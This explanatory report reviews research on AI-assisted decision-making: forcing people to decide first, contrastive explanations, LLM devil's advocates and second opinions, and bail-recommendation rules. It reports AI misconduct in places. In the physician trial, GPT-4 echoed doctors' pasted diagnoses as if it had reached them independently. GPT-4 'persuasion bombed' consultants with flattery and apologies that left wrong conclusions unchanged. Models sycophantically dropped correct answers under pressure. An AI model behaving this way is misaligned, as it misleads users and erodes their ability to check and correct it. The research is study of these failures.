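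The averages suggest this is because people did slightly worse with forcing when the AI was right, removing the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% with an ordinary explanation. That loss applied to three times as many meals as the gain did, so the two roughly cancelled out. Applying the sensitivity formula to these figures gives about 0.2 for ordinary explanations and 0.5 for forcing, so people seem to have become somewhat better at telling good advice from bad, as well as more sceptical. These estimates are rough because each person saw only three wrong suggestions per design.

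The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting or asking. The confidence prompt made no detectable difference, although it flagged the kind of case where people needed to be careful.

### Who gained, and who minded

The meal experiment is often cited as evidence of a trade-off between effectiveness and popularity. Buçinca and colleagues found that people did best on the AI's mistakes with the designs they trusted and liked least. That finding is a correlation, and the average ratings differed only slightly. On a five-point scale, people rated their wish to use the system at 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 with ordinary explanations, and their trust at 3.72 and 3.91. Both differences could be due to chance. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64) but the task no harder.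 The study lasted only 15 minutes, so it doesn't show how people would feel after a year of waiting 30 seconds for each answer.

The researchers also worried that forcing would mainly help people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. They measured this trait with a short questionnaire and split participants at the median score. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% among people high in the trait. Among people low in it, the share rose from 3% to 6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

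The gap between the groups looks smaller for the choice of ingredient alone, where forcing raised accuracy on the AI's mistakes from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. Although the high group gained more, it was the only one that trusted and preferred the forcing designs significantly less than ordinary explanations.

Later evidence weakens the case for designing around need for cognition. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 people judge eight loan applications, most of them with AI help. People high and low in the trait did not differ significantly in accuracy or mental effort. But the study had no forcing step, so forcing might still help one group more than the other.

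### Deciding first, in the clinic

Online workers choosing ingredients have little experience to draw on and little at stake. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) ran a test with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease. Eleven saw the AI's assessment at once, and the other eight saw it only after giving their own answers.

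When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its assessment from the start agreed with it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who made their own decision first. Accuracy was similar, at 91% and 90% respectively. The AI alone was right on 94% of findings, judged against the majority view of at least ten other radiologists.

Deciding first did not clearly help the radiologists tell right advice from wrong. On findings where experts usually agree, radiologists who decided first followed right advice 94% of the time and wrong advice 34% of the time. Those who saw the AI's advice from the start followed right advice 96% of the time and wrong advice 38% of the time. Sensitivity to whether the advice was right was about 2 in both groups, so deciding first mainly made radiologists a little less ready to accept advice, right or wrong. With so few radiologists, the experiment could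 have missed a modest improvement.

Physicians did at least as well when the AI gave its analysis first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 American doctors worked through written cases with a customised GPT-4. Some saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. Others answered first, using ordinary references such as medical websites, then revised their answers after seeing the AI's analysis. In both versions, the system could also compare the doctor's analysis with its own and criticise each diagnosis.

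| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary references only | 75% |
| Doctors who decided first, then saw the AI | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% interval from −2 to 8). But on the final diagnosis and the next steps for the patient, doctors who saw the AI first scored 9 points higher (interval from 1 to 16). They may have followed the AI more readily, which helps when it is usually right. The trial measured scores, not how often doctors accepted wrong advice, so it can't show whether deciding first protected them from the AI's mistakes.

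The trial also exposed a problem that could not arise in the meal experiment, where the AI never saw the participants' answers. Doctors who decided before consulting the AI then pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it often repeated them. The AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of 29 such cases, compared with 3% of 29 matched cases where the AI had not seen a doctor's answer.

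A doctor whose first diagnosis is wrong may then get what looks like independent confirmation. An organisation can prevent this by having the AI record its own answer before it receives the person's.

### A question in place of an answer

A forcing step can ask for less than a full decision, which may be impractical to require when the AI has written a long document. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested shorter prompts with 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, a second had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, a third had to do both, and a control group did neither.

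Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and didn't increase mental effort. Combining the two prompts was no better, and possibly worse. Users still thought the "what if" question was more helpful.

For the grant reviewer, a similar prompt might be "What does this rejection assume about the applicant?" If the AI recommends rejecting an application because it omits staff costs, the reviewer might realise that this assumes the venture pays its staff, and check whether they are volunteers. But recommending whether to accept an application is different from planning a piece of writing, so a programme would need to test the question on its own reviewers.

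### Pilates rather than resistance training

All these designs take some of the person's time before the advice arrives. A system could avoid that by predicting the person's answer. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) built one that recommends exercise for fictional people and explains why its choice is better than the one a layperson would probably make.

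Natalie, one of the fictional people, is a retired 62-year-old who does little exercise. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor group activities. The AI recommends pilates. It predicts that most people would choose resistance training, so it concedes that resistance training may build more muscle, but explains that pilates does more for flexibility. A one-sided explanation would list everything that makes pilates suitable, including its low intensity and indoor setting, without mentioning resistance training.

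To make the prediction, the researchers collected laypeople's unaided choices for other fictional people. They used these choices to estimate how much weight laypeople give to each consideration, such as building muscle or exercising indoors. They estimated a separate set of weights from an exercise scientist's choices. The system scores every exercise with both sets. It predicts that the person will choose the exercise that scores highest on the lay weights, excluding the one the AI recommends.

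The system then compares the two exercises on each consideration:

difference = expert weight × (fit of the AI's choice − fit of the predicted answer)

A positive difference is a reason for the AI's choice, and a negative one is a reason for the person's likely answer. The explanation leaves out anything with a difference of zero. Here is a simplified version of Natalie's case, with invented figures.

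| Consideration | Fit of pilates | Fit of resistance training | Expert weight | Lay weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds muscle | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Improves flexibility | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the expert weights, pilates scores 3 and resistance training 2. With the lay weights, pilates scores 5 and resistance training 6, because laypeople pay too much attention to muscle. The differences are −1 for muscle and +2 for flexibility. GPT-4 turns them into prose and adds the facts a reader needs, such as how pilates improves flexibility. The explanation therefore focuses on what the reader probably underrated.

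### Doing better once the AI is gone

To find out whether people learned anything, the researchers had 628 online participants choose among seven exercises for a series of fictional people. Each participant made five choices alone, 14 in one of five conditions, and then five more alone. The AI was right on 10 of the 14.

One group had no AI, and another saw recommendations with one-sided explanations. A third saw contrastive explanations based on the predicted answer, and a fourth saw ones based on a randomly chosen exercise. The last group answered first. If their answer differed from the AI's, the system explained why the AI's choice was better, and if it matched, they saw a one-sided explanation supporting it.

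The table shows how people did on the final five choices, adjusted for how they had done on the first five, and how often they had followed the AI's wrong recommendations.

| What people saw | Correct without AI afterwards | Wrong recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with the predicted answer | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random answer | 41% | 54% |
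| Contrast with the person's own first answer | 43% | 59% |

People who saw contrasts with the predicted answer scored 8 percentage points higher than those who saw one-sided explanations (p = 0.02), an average of 0.4 more correct answers on a five-question test. The test came straight after the practice, so we don't know how long the improvement lasts.

These contrasts did not detectably reduce accuracy, though the data are still compatible with a small loss. While they had the AI, people were right 56% of the time with the contrasts and 58% of the time with one-sided explanations. People working without AI were right about 30% of the time, and the AI was right 71% of the time, so both kinds of explanation helped a lot but left people well short of the AI.

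The improvement in skill did not depend on need for cognition. It was larger among people who scored highly for actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own beliefs. After seeing contrasts with the predicted answer, high scorers got 52% right and low scorers got 42%.

Contrastive explanations did not reduce over-reliance, perhaps partly because of how the researchers constructed the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, it recommended the wrong exercise that laypeople were most likely to choose, and the explanation compared it with another wrong exercise. Many people would have chosen the AI's exercise anyway, and the explanation could not lead those who doubted it to the right answer.

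The same method also meant the predicted answer was never correct. Participants read on the screen that "many people" would choose it, so anyone who noticed the pattern could rule out one of the seven options. In practice, the usual human answer will sometimes be right when the AI is wrong. The system would then give people reasons to abandon a correct answer. The experiment didn't test how often people would abandon a predicted answer that was correct.

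### Why unaided skill matters for disagreeing

A person who rejects a wrong recommendation still has to find the right answer. When the AI was wrong in the exercise experiment, people with AI help followed its recommendation about 57% of the time and chose the right exercise only 14% of the time. In the remaining 29% or so of cases, they rejected the recommendation but chose another wrong exercise. Only about a third of their rejections were therefore productive overrides. In the meal experiment, about half of the rejections under the forcing designs led to the right ingredient.

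A grant reviewer has only two options, so rejecting a wrong recommendation always leads to the right decision. But the reviewer still needs to know which recommendations are wrong, and someone who can't assess an application alone has only the AI's reasons to judge by.

An experiment with radiologists suggests how much skill can matter when an AI's suggestions are wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI product. When the suggestions were correct, the least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly and the most experienced 82%. When the suggestions were wrong, those figures fell to 20% and 46%. A hospital that checked its staff only on cases where the AI was right would therefore have seen almost no difference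 between the two groups.

Even the most experienced readers did far worse with wrong suggestions, so experience wasn't enough to protect them. They may also have differed from the others in more than skill. Still, the result fits the idea that people need their own judgement to compare with the AI's.

Relying on a system for years can erode that judgement. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study of accountants whose employer stopped using software that had managed its fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment. The extent of the accountants' skill loss became apparent only after the software was gone. Explanations that teach could slow such a decline while still giving people the recommendation.

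The exercise experiment doesn't show that the people who learned more also became better at rejecting bad advice. People made the final five choices without AI, and over-reliance during practice was no lower than with one-sided explanations. A follow-up could give the same people more recommendations, some of them wrong, and compare how many mistakes each group caught.

### Holding on to a first answer

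Answering first can protect people from bad advice, but it can also stop them from using good advice. The veterinary radiologists who decided first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's. When they disagreed with the AI, they changed their answer about 5% of the time, although the AI was more accurate than they were. Fogliato and colleagues also found that these radiologists rated the AI as less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

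The doctors were much more willing to revise than the radiologists. After seeing the AI's analysis, they improved their final diagnosis or next steps in about 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%. The radiologists had seen only flags and percentages, while the doctors saw a critique of their own diagnoses. People may find it harder to dismiss a response to their reasoning than a bare verdict.

That makes such a response more dangerous when the AI is wrong. In the exercise experiment, people who gave their own answer first followed as many wrong recommendations as people who saw a one-sided explanation straight away. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that an explanation aimed at a person's own answer was persuasive enough to cancel out the benefit of deciding first. Similarly, in the coin-flip trial, most analysts who had already taken a side switched when the agent argued against them. Asking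 for a first answer therefore offers little protection if the AI then argues only against that answer.

People who saw the contrast after giving their own answer also felt less competent and less free to choose than those who saw a contrast with a predicted answer. The predicted-answer group felt about as free as people with no AI, but they followed as many wrong recommendations as everyone else.

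Predicting the person's answer avoids this irritation, but the prediction may be wrong. The random contrasts give some idea of how much a wrong prediction reduces the benefit. They left people only 2 points better at unaided decisions than one-sided explanations did, compared with 8 points for predicted contrasts, although the difference between random and predicted contrasts could be chance (p = 0.09). Even a random exercise usually suited the fictional person in some way, but in medicine a random treatment might be for a different disease, and reading why the AI rejected it would waste a doctor's time.

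The system used a single model of the average layperson, although people's choices varied widely. Buçinca and colleagues suggest training a model on each person's past decisions, or using an official guideline as the expected answer. A guideline may work well for doctors, who often start from one. Grant reviewers judging whether a proposal deserves another look have no such guideline, and their own past decisions may be too few to predict the next one.

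### When to ask for an answer first

Deciding first adds less time than one might expect. The veterinary radiologists took about three minutes per X-ray on average in either order. The doctors took 688 seconds per case when they decided first and 631 when they saw the AI first, a difference that could be chance. After the researchers excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions, the time for deciding first rose to 723 seconds and the difference became statistically significant. An extra minute and a half is reasonable for a difficult diagnosis, but it would take up more than half of the two and a half minutes that MIT Solve's screeners had for each application. Several staff members there had still suggested judging first.

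Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. A grant programme could ask reviewers for their own answer first when the AI's confidence fell below a threshold, and otherwise show the AI's advice immediately. That would save time, but reviewers would soon work out that being asked first meant the AI was unsure.

Asking for a first answer on a random sample of applications as well would make the request less revealing. It would also give the programme a record of how well its reviewers judge without advice, which would show if their skill began to decline.

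## Assigned dissent, and systems that argue back

Someone who gives their own answer first is still outmatched if the AI then argues only against it. A designer can assign the opposing case to someone else. Organisations have long done this in meetings by appointing a devil's advocate to argue against whatever the group favours. People often do this badly because they don't believe their own arguments and worry about how colleagues will react. The second problem doesn't apply to a language model, which has no standing in the group to lose.

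### A devil's advocate in the group chat

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested this with 120 online groups that each began with three people. The groups predicted whether each of eight criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. For each defendant, members made their own predictions, saw one from a model called RiskComp, discussed the case in a chat and then gave their final answers. The majority answer became the group's decision. RiskComp was right on only about 56% of cases on average. It did worst on Black defendants with few earlier offences, because the researchers had removed such people from its training data.

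GPT-3.5 played the devil's advocate in four versions. Two argued against RiskComp's prediction, and two against the view that most of the group held at the start. In each pair, one version posted three short criticisms before the discussion, while the other joined in and replied whenever a member defended the view it opposed.

Only the interactive version that argued against RiskComp detectably improved accuracy over having no devil's advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations (95% interval 0.002 to 0.269), or at most about 7 percentage points. The study tested four versions and the p-value was 0.047, so this gain could easily be due to chance. No version detectably reduced how often groups followed wrong predictions.

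The gain also came mainly with the kinds of defendants RiskComp had been trained on, although a dissenter would have been most useful with the others. The devil's advocate had RiskComp's predictions but no information about the gap in the model's training data. One group was asked, "Is the RiskComp model biased against Black defendants?" The model was biased, but the question came with no evidence, so the group could only guess.

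Posting three criticisms of RiskComp at the start may have made groups follow its correct predictions more often (p = 0.062). If that effect is real, a weak objection can make a group more likely to follow a recommendation, because members feel they have heard the case against it.

The devil's advocate added little to most aspects of workload, such as mental effort and time pressure. But people whose groups had the interactive critic of RiskComp rated their own performance lowest, although their groups were the most accurate. They also rated their teammates' contributions as less useful than people with no devil's advocate did (3.82 against 4.41 out of 5). An organisation that chose a version based on users' ratings of their own performance would reject the only one that seemed to help.

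GPT-3.5 sometimes repeated the same argument, which led some participants to ignore it. A newer model may do better. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 with 138 groups of three, who had to pick the best of three job candidates. Each member had some facts that the others lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining what they knew. GPT-5 wasn't told the answer. It could summarise the discussion, prompt quiet members or, when a group seemed to be agreeing too soon, argue for another candidate. With its help, 56.5% of groups chose correctly, compared with 32.6% without.

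That is a large improvement, but the researchers didn't test the devil's advocate separately from the summaries and prompts. They also counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate. Groups with GPT-5 were more likely to vote unanimously, so part of the gain may have come from easier agreement, even though the tool was meant partly to prevent hasty consensus. No AI recommended a candidate, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-5 would help a group reject bad advice.

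An artificial dissenter may still matter to people with little power. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) tried one in groups where a junior member faced more powerful colleagues. One junior member said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Another thought the extra effort wasn't worth it if the outcome stayed the same.

*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) points out that most of these experiments used questions with a verifiable answer. Deciding whether a grant proposal deserves a second look is harder, because a group may hear a good objection and have no fact that settles it.

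### A second model with its own reasons

A devil's advocate argues against a recommendation whether or not there is a good reason to. If a second model has independently reached a different answer, the objection at least has some basis. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) tested this in *Dissenting Explanations*, where the task was to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones. Even random highlighting had raised accuracy on that task.

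The 178 participants each judged whether 20 reviews were real or fake, with predictions from a model that was wrong on eight. One group saw only the prediction, and another also saw highlighted words that supported it. A third group saw the prediction and highlights, then the opposite prediction from a second model, which was introduced with "Another model predicts that this review is" and had its own highlights. The last group saw words for and against the prediction, all from the first model.

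People followed wrong predictions less often when they saw the second model's dissent than when they saw only the supporting words (p < 0.001) or evidence on both sides from one model (p = 0.009). An opposing verdict from a separate source therefore seems to reduce this error more than opposing evidence alone does.

Accuracy did not change detectably. Reingold and colleagues infer that people did not simply become more sceptical, since that would have lowered accuracy. But the model was right on 12 reviews and wrong on eight, so general scepticism would have lowered accuracy only slightly. If dissent made people 15 percentage points less likely to follow each prediction, they would lose 1.8 correct answers and gain 1.2. Accuracy would fall by 3 percentage points, which the experiment could easily have missed with about 45 people in each group.

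The researchers also used only reviews on which the two models disagreed, about a tenth of the total. How often the dissenting model is right depends on the accuracy of both models. Suppose a grant programme's main model is right on 85 of 100 applications and a second model on 80, and they disagree on 15. One of them must be right each time they disagree, so the main model is right on ten of the 15 and the second model on five. A reviewer who always sided with the second model would correct five of the main model's mistakes and make ten new ones.

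The disagreement is still useful to a reviewer with limited time, who should look at those 15 applications first because the main model is right on only two-thirds of them, compared with 88% of the rest.

### Second opinions, offered or requested

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) measured both kinds of error. In its first experiment, 428 people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right on 15. Some also saw another person's judgement of each review, which matched the AI's about 77%, 50% or 30% of the time, depending on the group.

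Second opinions reduced over-reliance in all three groups and increased under-reliance. Even where the second opinions usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance fell by 0.26 standard deviations and under-reliance rose by 0.14. The increase in under-reliance was smaller but applied to three times as many reviews, so overall accuracy didn't detectably change. People took longer and felt more confident when they were right.

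Over-reliance fell most among people shown the second opinions that disagreed with the AI most often, although those opinions can't have been very accurate. The AI made five mistakes on the 20 reviews, so second opinions that matched it on only six could have been right on at most 11. People seem to have reacted more to the disagreement itself than to its quality. The pattern was much the same in a second experiment with 516 people, whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or another AI.

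Lu and colleagues noticed that many second opinions disagreed with the AI when it was right. In a third experiment, with 336 people, they let some participants decide when to request one. Among everyone given this choice, over-reliance again tended to fall and under-reliance to rise. Among people who requested at least one second opinion, over-reliance fell without a rise in under-reliance, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. That result is promising but less certain, because people who ask for a second opinion may differ from those who don't, even though the researchers compared them with similar people in the control group.

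*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) gave 348 people panels of AI advisers to help them predict things such as someone's income or whether a defendant would reoffend. Each adviser was a simple model with 70% accuracy, and GPT-4o wrote up the model's reasons. Three advisers led to more accurate decisions than one, but five were no better than three.

When the advisers agreed strongly, people followed them too readily. A single dissenter eased the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people. The researchers varied the size of the panel but did not control how much the advisers disagreed. Advisers probably disagree more on hard cases, so the difficulty of the cases may have caused some of the confusion. It would still be more sensible for a grant programme to try one dissenting opinion than five.

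### When consultants challenged GPT-4

In these designs, someone or something other than the reviewer disagrees with the AI. If the reviewer objects directly instead, the outcome depends on how the AI replies. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues examined how 72 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Many questioned GPT-4's suggestions, asked it to justify them or pointed out inconsistencies.

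The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and sorted the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies into the three classical kinds of rhetoric:

- Ethos is an appeal to credibility. GPT-4 displayed its calculations, or apologised for an error while describing it as minor.
- Logos is an appeal to logic. GPT-4 cited precise-looking figures and comparisons that supported its original conclusion.
- Pathos is an appeal to emotion. GPT-4 praised the consultant's judgement and wrote about "we", as if the two were partners.

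The researchers call the pattern they found persuasion bombing. When a consultant first objected, GPT-4 added statistics and other information to support its answer. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes large volumes of data and analysis that nobody had requested. If the consultant persisted, the replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. Further objections brought a wider mix of these appeals.

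An apology that leaves the conclusion unchanged is especially misleading because it looks like a correction. If a consultant points out a wrong growth figure and GPT-4 responds with an apology and a new table, the consultant may assume that it has reworked its recommendation using the correct figure.

The study describes GPT-4's replies much better than their effects. Randazzo says that users end up persuaded or "just simply beaten down enough" to accept the output. To show that, the researchers would have had to randomly assign some consultants to a version of GPT-4 that answered objections neutrally, and compare the final recommendations. Without that comparison, we can't tell how many consultants abandoned a sound objection because of GPT-4's rhetoric, or how many would have kept its answer anyway.

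The link between stronger objections and stronger persuasion is also not very surprising, because someone who asks for a justification five times will get more of it than someone who asks once, and some of it may be relevant evidence. The sample is unclear too. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, and the 72 may be those in a larger experiment who tried to check GPT-4's output.

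Downes (2026) objects that the researchers studied a 2023 model and doubts that the business case has a correct answer. Downes also argues that a student, too, might defend an approach against a professor's judgement. That is fair, and a system should defend a right answer. But GPT-4 defended wrong answers in the same style, so the consultants could not tell whether the answer they had was right.

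### Models that back down

Other research finds the opposite problem, that language models often abandon correct answers when a user objects. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" and 15% to 34% when given false counter-claims.

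Better arguments aren't always more persuasive. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that one style of casual challenge persuaded models 84.5% of the time, compared with 56.1% for a full rebuttal. It also found that adding reasoning to a rebuttal made it more persuasive, even when the reasoning was flawed.

Backing down is a problem partly because objections ruin more right answers than they produce. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), one model gave up 41.8% of its correct answers under pressure but corrected only 12.5% of its wrong ones. At those rates, if a user objected to 100 answers, 70 of them right, the model would give up about 29 right answers and correct about four wrong ones. *Not One Belief* (2026) also found that challenges with no content made models abandon correct answers without correcting wrong ones.

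Frontier models vary widely in how often they agree with a student who is mistaken. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave models a student's correct solution to an engineering problem, along with the student's insistence that it was wrong. On problems they had solved themselves, the leading companies' models wrongly rejected the solution 12.4% of the time overall. The rate ranged from 1.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 25.5% for its older Gemini 3.1 Pro.

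The kind of objection may partly explain why GPT-4 defended its position with the consultants when so many models back down. The consultants often asked it to justify a long analysis, while the models in these tests were mostly told that a short answer was wrong. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, compared eleven frontier models in about 760,000 controlled trials. The models that yielded most when a user asserted the opposite answer were generally not the ones that yielded most when a user only expressed doubt. An organisation therefore can't assume that a model that resists one kind of objection will resist another.

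### What should the system do with an objection?

Suppose the AI recommends rejecting a grant application because the budget omits staff costs, and the reviewer objects that the staff are volunteers. A system that defends its answer might reply with figures on how many ventures fail through poor budgeting, which may be accurate but have nothing to do with volunteers. A system that gives way at once would apologise and recommend acceptance without checking the claim. A better reply would address the objection by pointing out that page 3 describes the field workers as volunteers, but page 7 mentions two salaried coordinators who aren't in the budget.

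The table shows what happens if reviewers object to 100 recommendations, 70 of which are correct, and then accept whatever the system replies. The figures are invented, including the error rates for the system that checks the disputed point.

| How the system responds | Right recommendations kept (of 70) | Wrong recommendations kept (of 30) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defends its answer | 70 | 30 | 70 |
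| Always gives way | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Checks the disputed point | 63 | 9 | 84 |

The first two systems fail because a reviewer learns nothing from a defence or retraction that the system would have given whether or not its recommendation was right. With the third system, recommendations that survive an objection are right about 88% of the time, compared with only 25% for those it withdraws.

A system that always defends its answers wears down reviewers who have found a real mistake, so it suppresses productive overrides. Experience may not teach people to resist it. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), where participants got no feedback on their answers, an assistant's persuasiveness was not related to its earlier accuracy.

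A system that gives in as soon as the reviewer questions it turns any passing doubt into under-reliance, even though it seems to respect the reviewer's discretion. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) notes that a user who doubts a correct answer is least able to notice that the retraction is wrong. The reviewer may also count the retraction as independent support for their doubt, much as doctors could when GPT-4 repeated the diagnoses they had pasted in.

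Making a model more stubborn isn't enough to fix this. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes dropping a correct answer when the user offers no new information from correcting a wrong answer when the user supplies relevant evidence. As its title indicates, training a model not to do the first can make it worse at the second. A model that kept its answer when asked "are you sure?" would still be no use to a reviewer if it also ignored relevant evidence on page 7 of the budget.

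A programme can test how a system responds to disagreement before giving it to reviewers. It could take past applications with known outcomes and answer each of the system's recommendations with a baseless objection and, separately, with a factual correction where one exists. A good system would rarely change its answer after a baseless objection, but usually would after a correction that matters to the recommendation. The wording should match what reviewers actually write, because models' responses depend heavily on it.

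A system that replies with evidence on the disputed point might cite a page that doesn't say what the system claims, or quote only the passages that favour its recommendation. It should link to the passage and include anything that supports the objection. None of these studies compared all three kinds of reply in a setting where people made the final decisions, so the case for replying with evidence rests on how the other two kinds fail and on how useful checkable evidence has been elsewhere.

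Walsh reports that the BCG researchers also recommend separate "judge agents", AI systems that criticise another system's output and raise counterpoints. The user then doesn't have to argue with the system that wrote the answer. But a judge agent gives a second opinion, and if it often objects to correct answers, it will probably increase under-reliance, as the second opinions on film reviews did.

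### A button is not a counter-argument

The MIT Solve researchers suggested an interface that invites users to disagree. The simplest version is a sentence such as "You may disagree with this recommendation", or a button marked "Challenge". A reviewer learns nothing about the application from either, but can learn something from a real counter-argument, such as that the missing staff costs may reflect the use of volunteers.

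None of these experiments tested an invitation to disagree on its own. The closest was the option to request a second opinion, but anyone who used it also got a new judgement to consider. Even so, it wasn't clearly better overall than showing second opinions to everyone. The devil's advocate also went beyond an invitation by posting three criticisms of RiskComp, and it didn't detectably reduce over-reliance.

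Even without a formal process to support it, a sentence inviting disagreement might help a junior reviewer who has spotted a mistake but fears that disagreeing will look insubordinate. An official procedure for overruling the AI could be more convincing, because staff would know what happens to their objections.

A trial could show reviewers the same recommendations alone, with a bare invitation to disagree, or with a counter-argument drawn from the application. If the invitation made reviewers reject right and wrong recommendations equally often, it would only have made them more contrary. A fourth group could get a working "Challenge" button that gave half of them a defence of the recommendation and the other half evidence on the point they had disputed.

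## Rules for overruling a recommendation: bail and child protection

Whether a reviewer presses a "Challenge" button depends partly on what happens next. A reviewer with modest doubts might overrule the AI if it takes one click, but not if it takes a written justification and a manager's signature. The reviewer may also wonder who will be blamed if the decision turns out badly. Courts in Kentucky and a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania introduced such rules alongside risk scores, and researchers have studied how staff responded in real cases. Neither tool produces written explanations, so these cases mainly show the effects of the rules.

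### A few words on the phone

In Kentucky, a judge usually sets bail by phone within a day of an arrest. A court officer describes the defendant and the alleged offence, and the judge takes a few minutes to decide whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines decisions made from 2011 to 2013. A 12-question checklist then gave each defendant 0 to 24 points for things like a pending case or an earlier failure to appear in court. Up to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Judges heard the risk level but not the points.

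In June 2011, a new state law introduced a recommendation to release all low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. There was no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The state chose this cut-off because it wanted fewer people in jail. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been waiving money bail in only 32% of cases. To match the judges' existing practice, the recommendation would have had to cover only defendants who scored below 4 points, instead of below 14.

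Judges who departed from the recommendation had to give a reason, but Albright reports that a few spoken words, such as "flight risk", were enough. The Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release and bail options of verified and eligible defendant* required written reasons only when a judge refused to let a defendant work off bail at $100 for each day in jail.

Overruling a recommendation was easy, and judges did it often. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the median judge did so about two-thirds of the time. Some judges followed the recommendation in more than 70% of cases and others almost never. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who got out of jail before trial rose only from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it had fallen below its original level.

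### Who takes the blame

The recommendation still changed what judges did, and Albright's explanation is that it changed who would take the blame for a mistake. If a judge waives money bail and the defendant commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake. If the judge requires money and the defendant stays in jail, nobody can find out whether release would have been safe. In Albright's model, a judge waives money bail when

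chance of misconduct × blame for it < chance that money bail leads to detention × cost of detention

Suppose money bail has a 50% chance of keeping a defendant in jail, and the judge gives detention a weight of 2, so the right-hand side is 1. If blame for misconduct has a weight of 8, the judge waives money bail only when the chance of misconduct is below 12.5%. If the judge can say that the legislature recommended release, the weight of blame might fall to 5, which would raise the limit to 20%. The judge would then waive money bail for a defendant with a 15% chance of misconduct, although the judge's estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

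Judges could already hear the risk levels before the law, so a recommendation that only conveyed information should have changed nothing. Albright tested this with about 131,000 cases. Before the law, judges waived money bail for 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Afterward, that rate rose by about 15 percentage points, with no similar increase for high-risk defendants.

A second comparison is between defendants just below and just above the cut-off. Those with 13 and 14 points are about equally risky, but only those with 13 got the recommendation. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to waive money bail just below the cut-off than just above it. The gap had already been 6.5 percentage points before the law, because "moderate" sounds safer than "high" and because defendants just above the cut-off more often had felony convictions. It therefore grew by 6.2 percentage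 points after the law.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimates that judges had used it in about 80% of cases, and that the recommendation alone therefore raised the rate at which they waived money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. Judges waived money bail for 16% of defendants with a risk score of 14, so this is a relative increase of 30% to 40%.

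These results are good evidence that the recommendation did more than inform judges, but weaker evidence that blame was the reason. Judges may have felt bound to respect the legislature's wishes, or may not have wanted to give a reason for departing from them. Albright's data don't distinguish between these explanations. The blame theory fits what happens before elections. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, judges seeking re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual rate shortly afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed.

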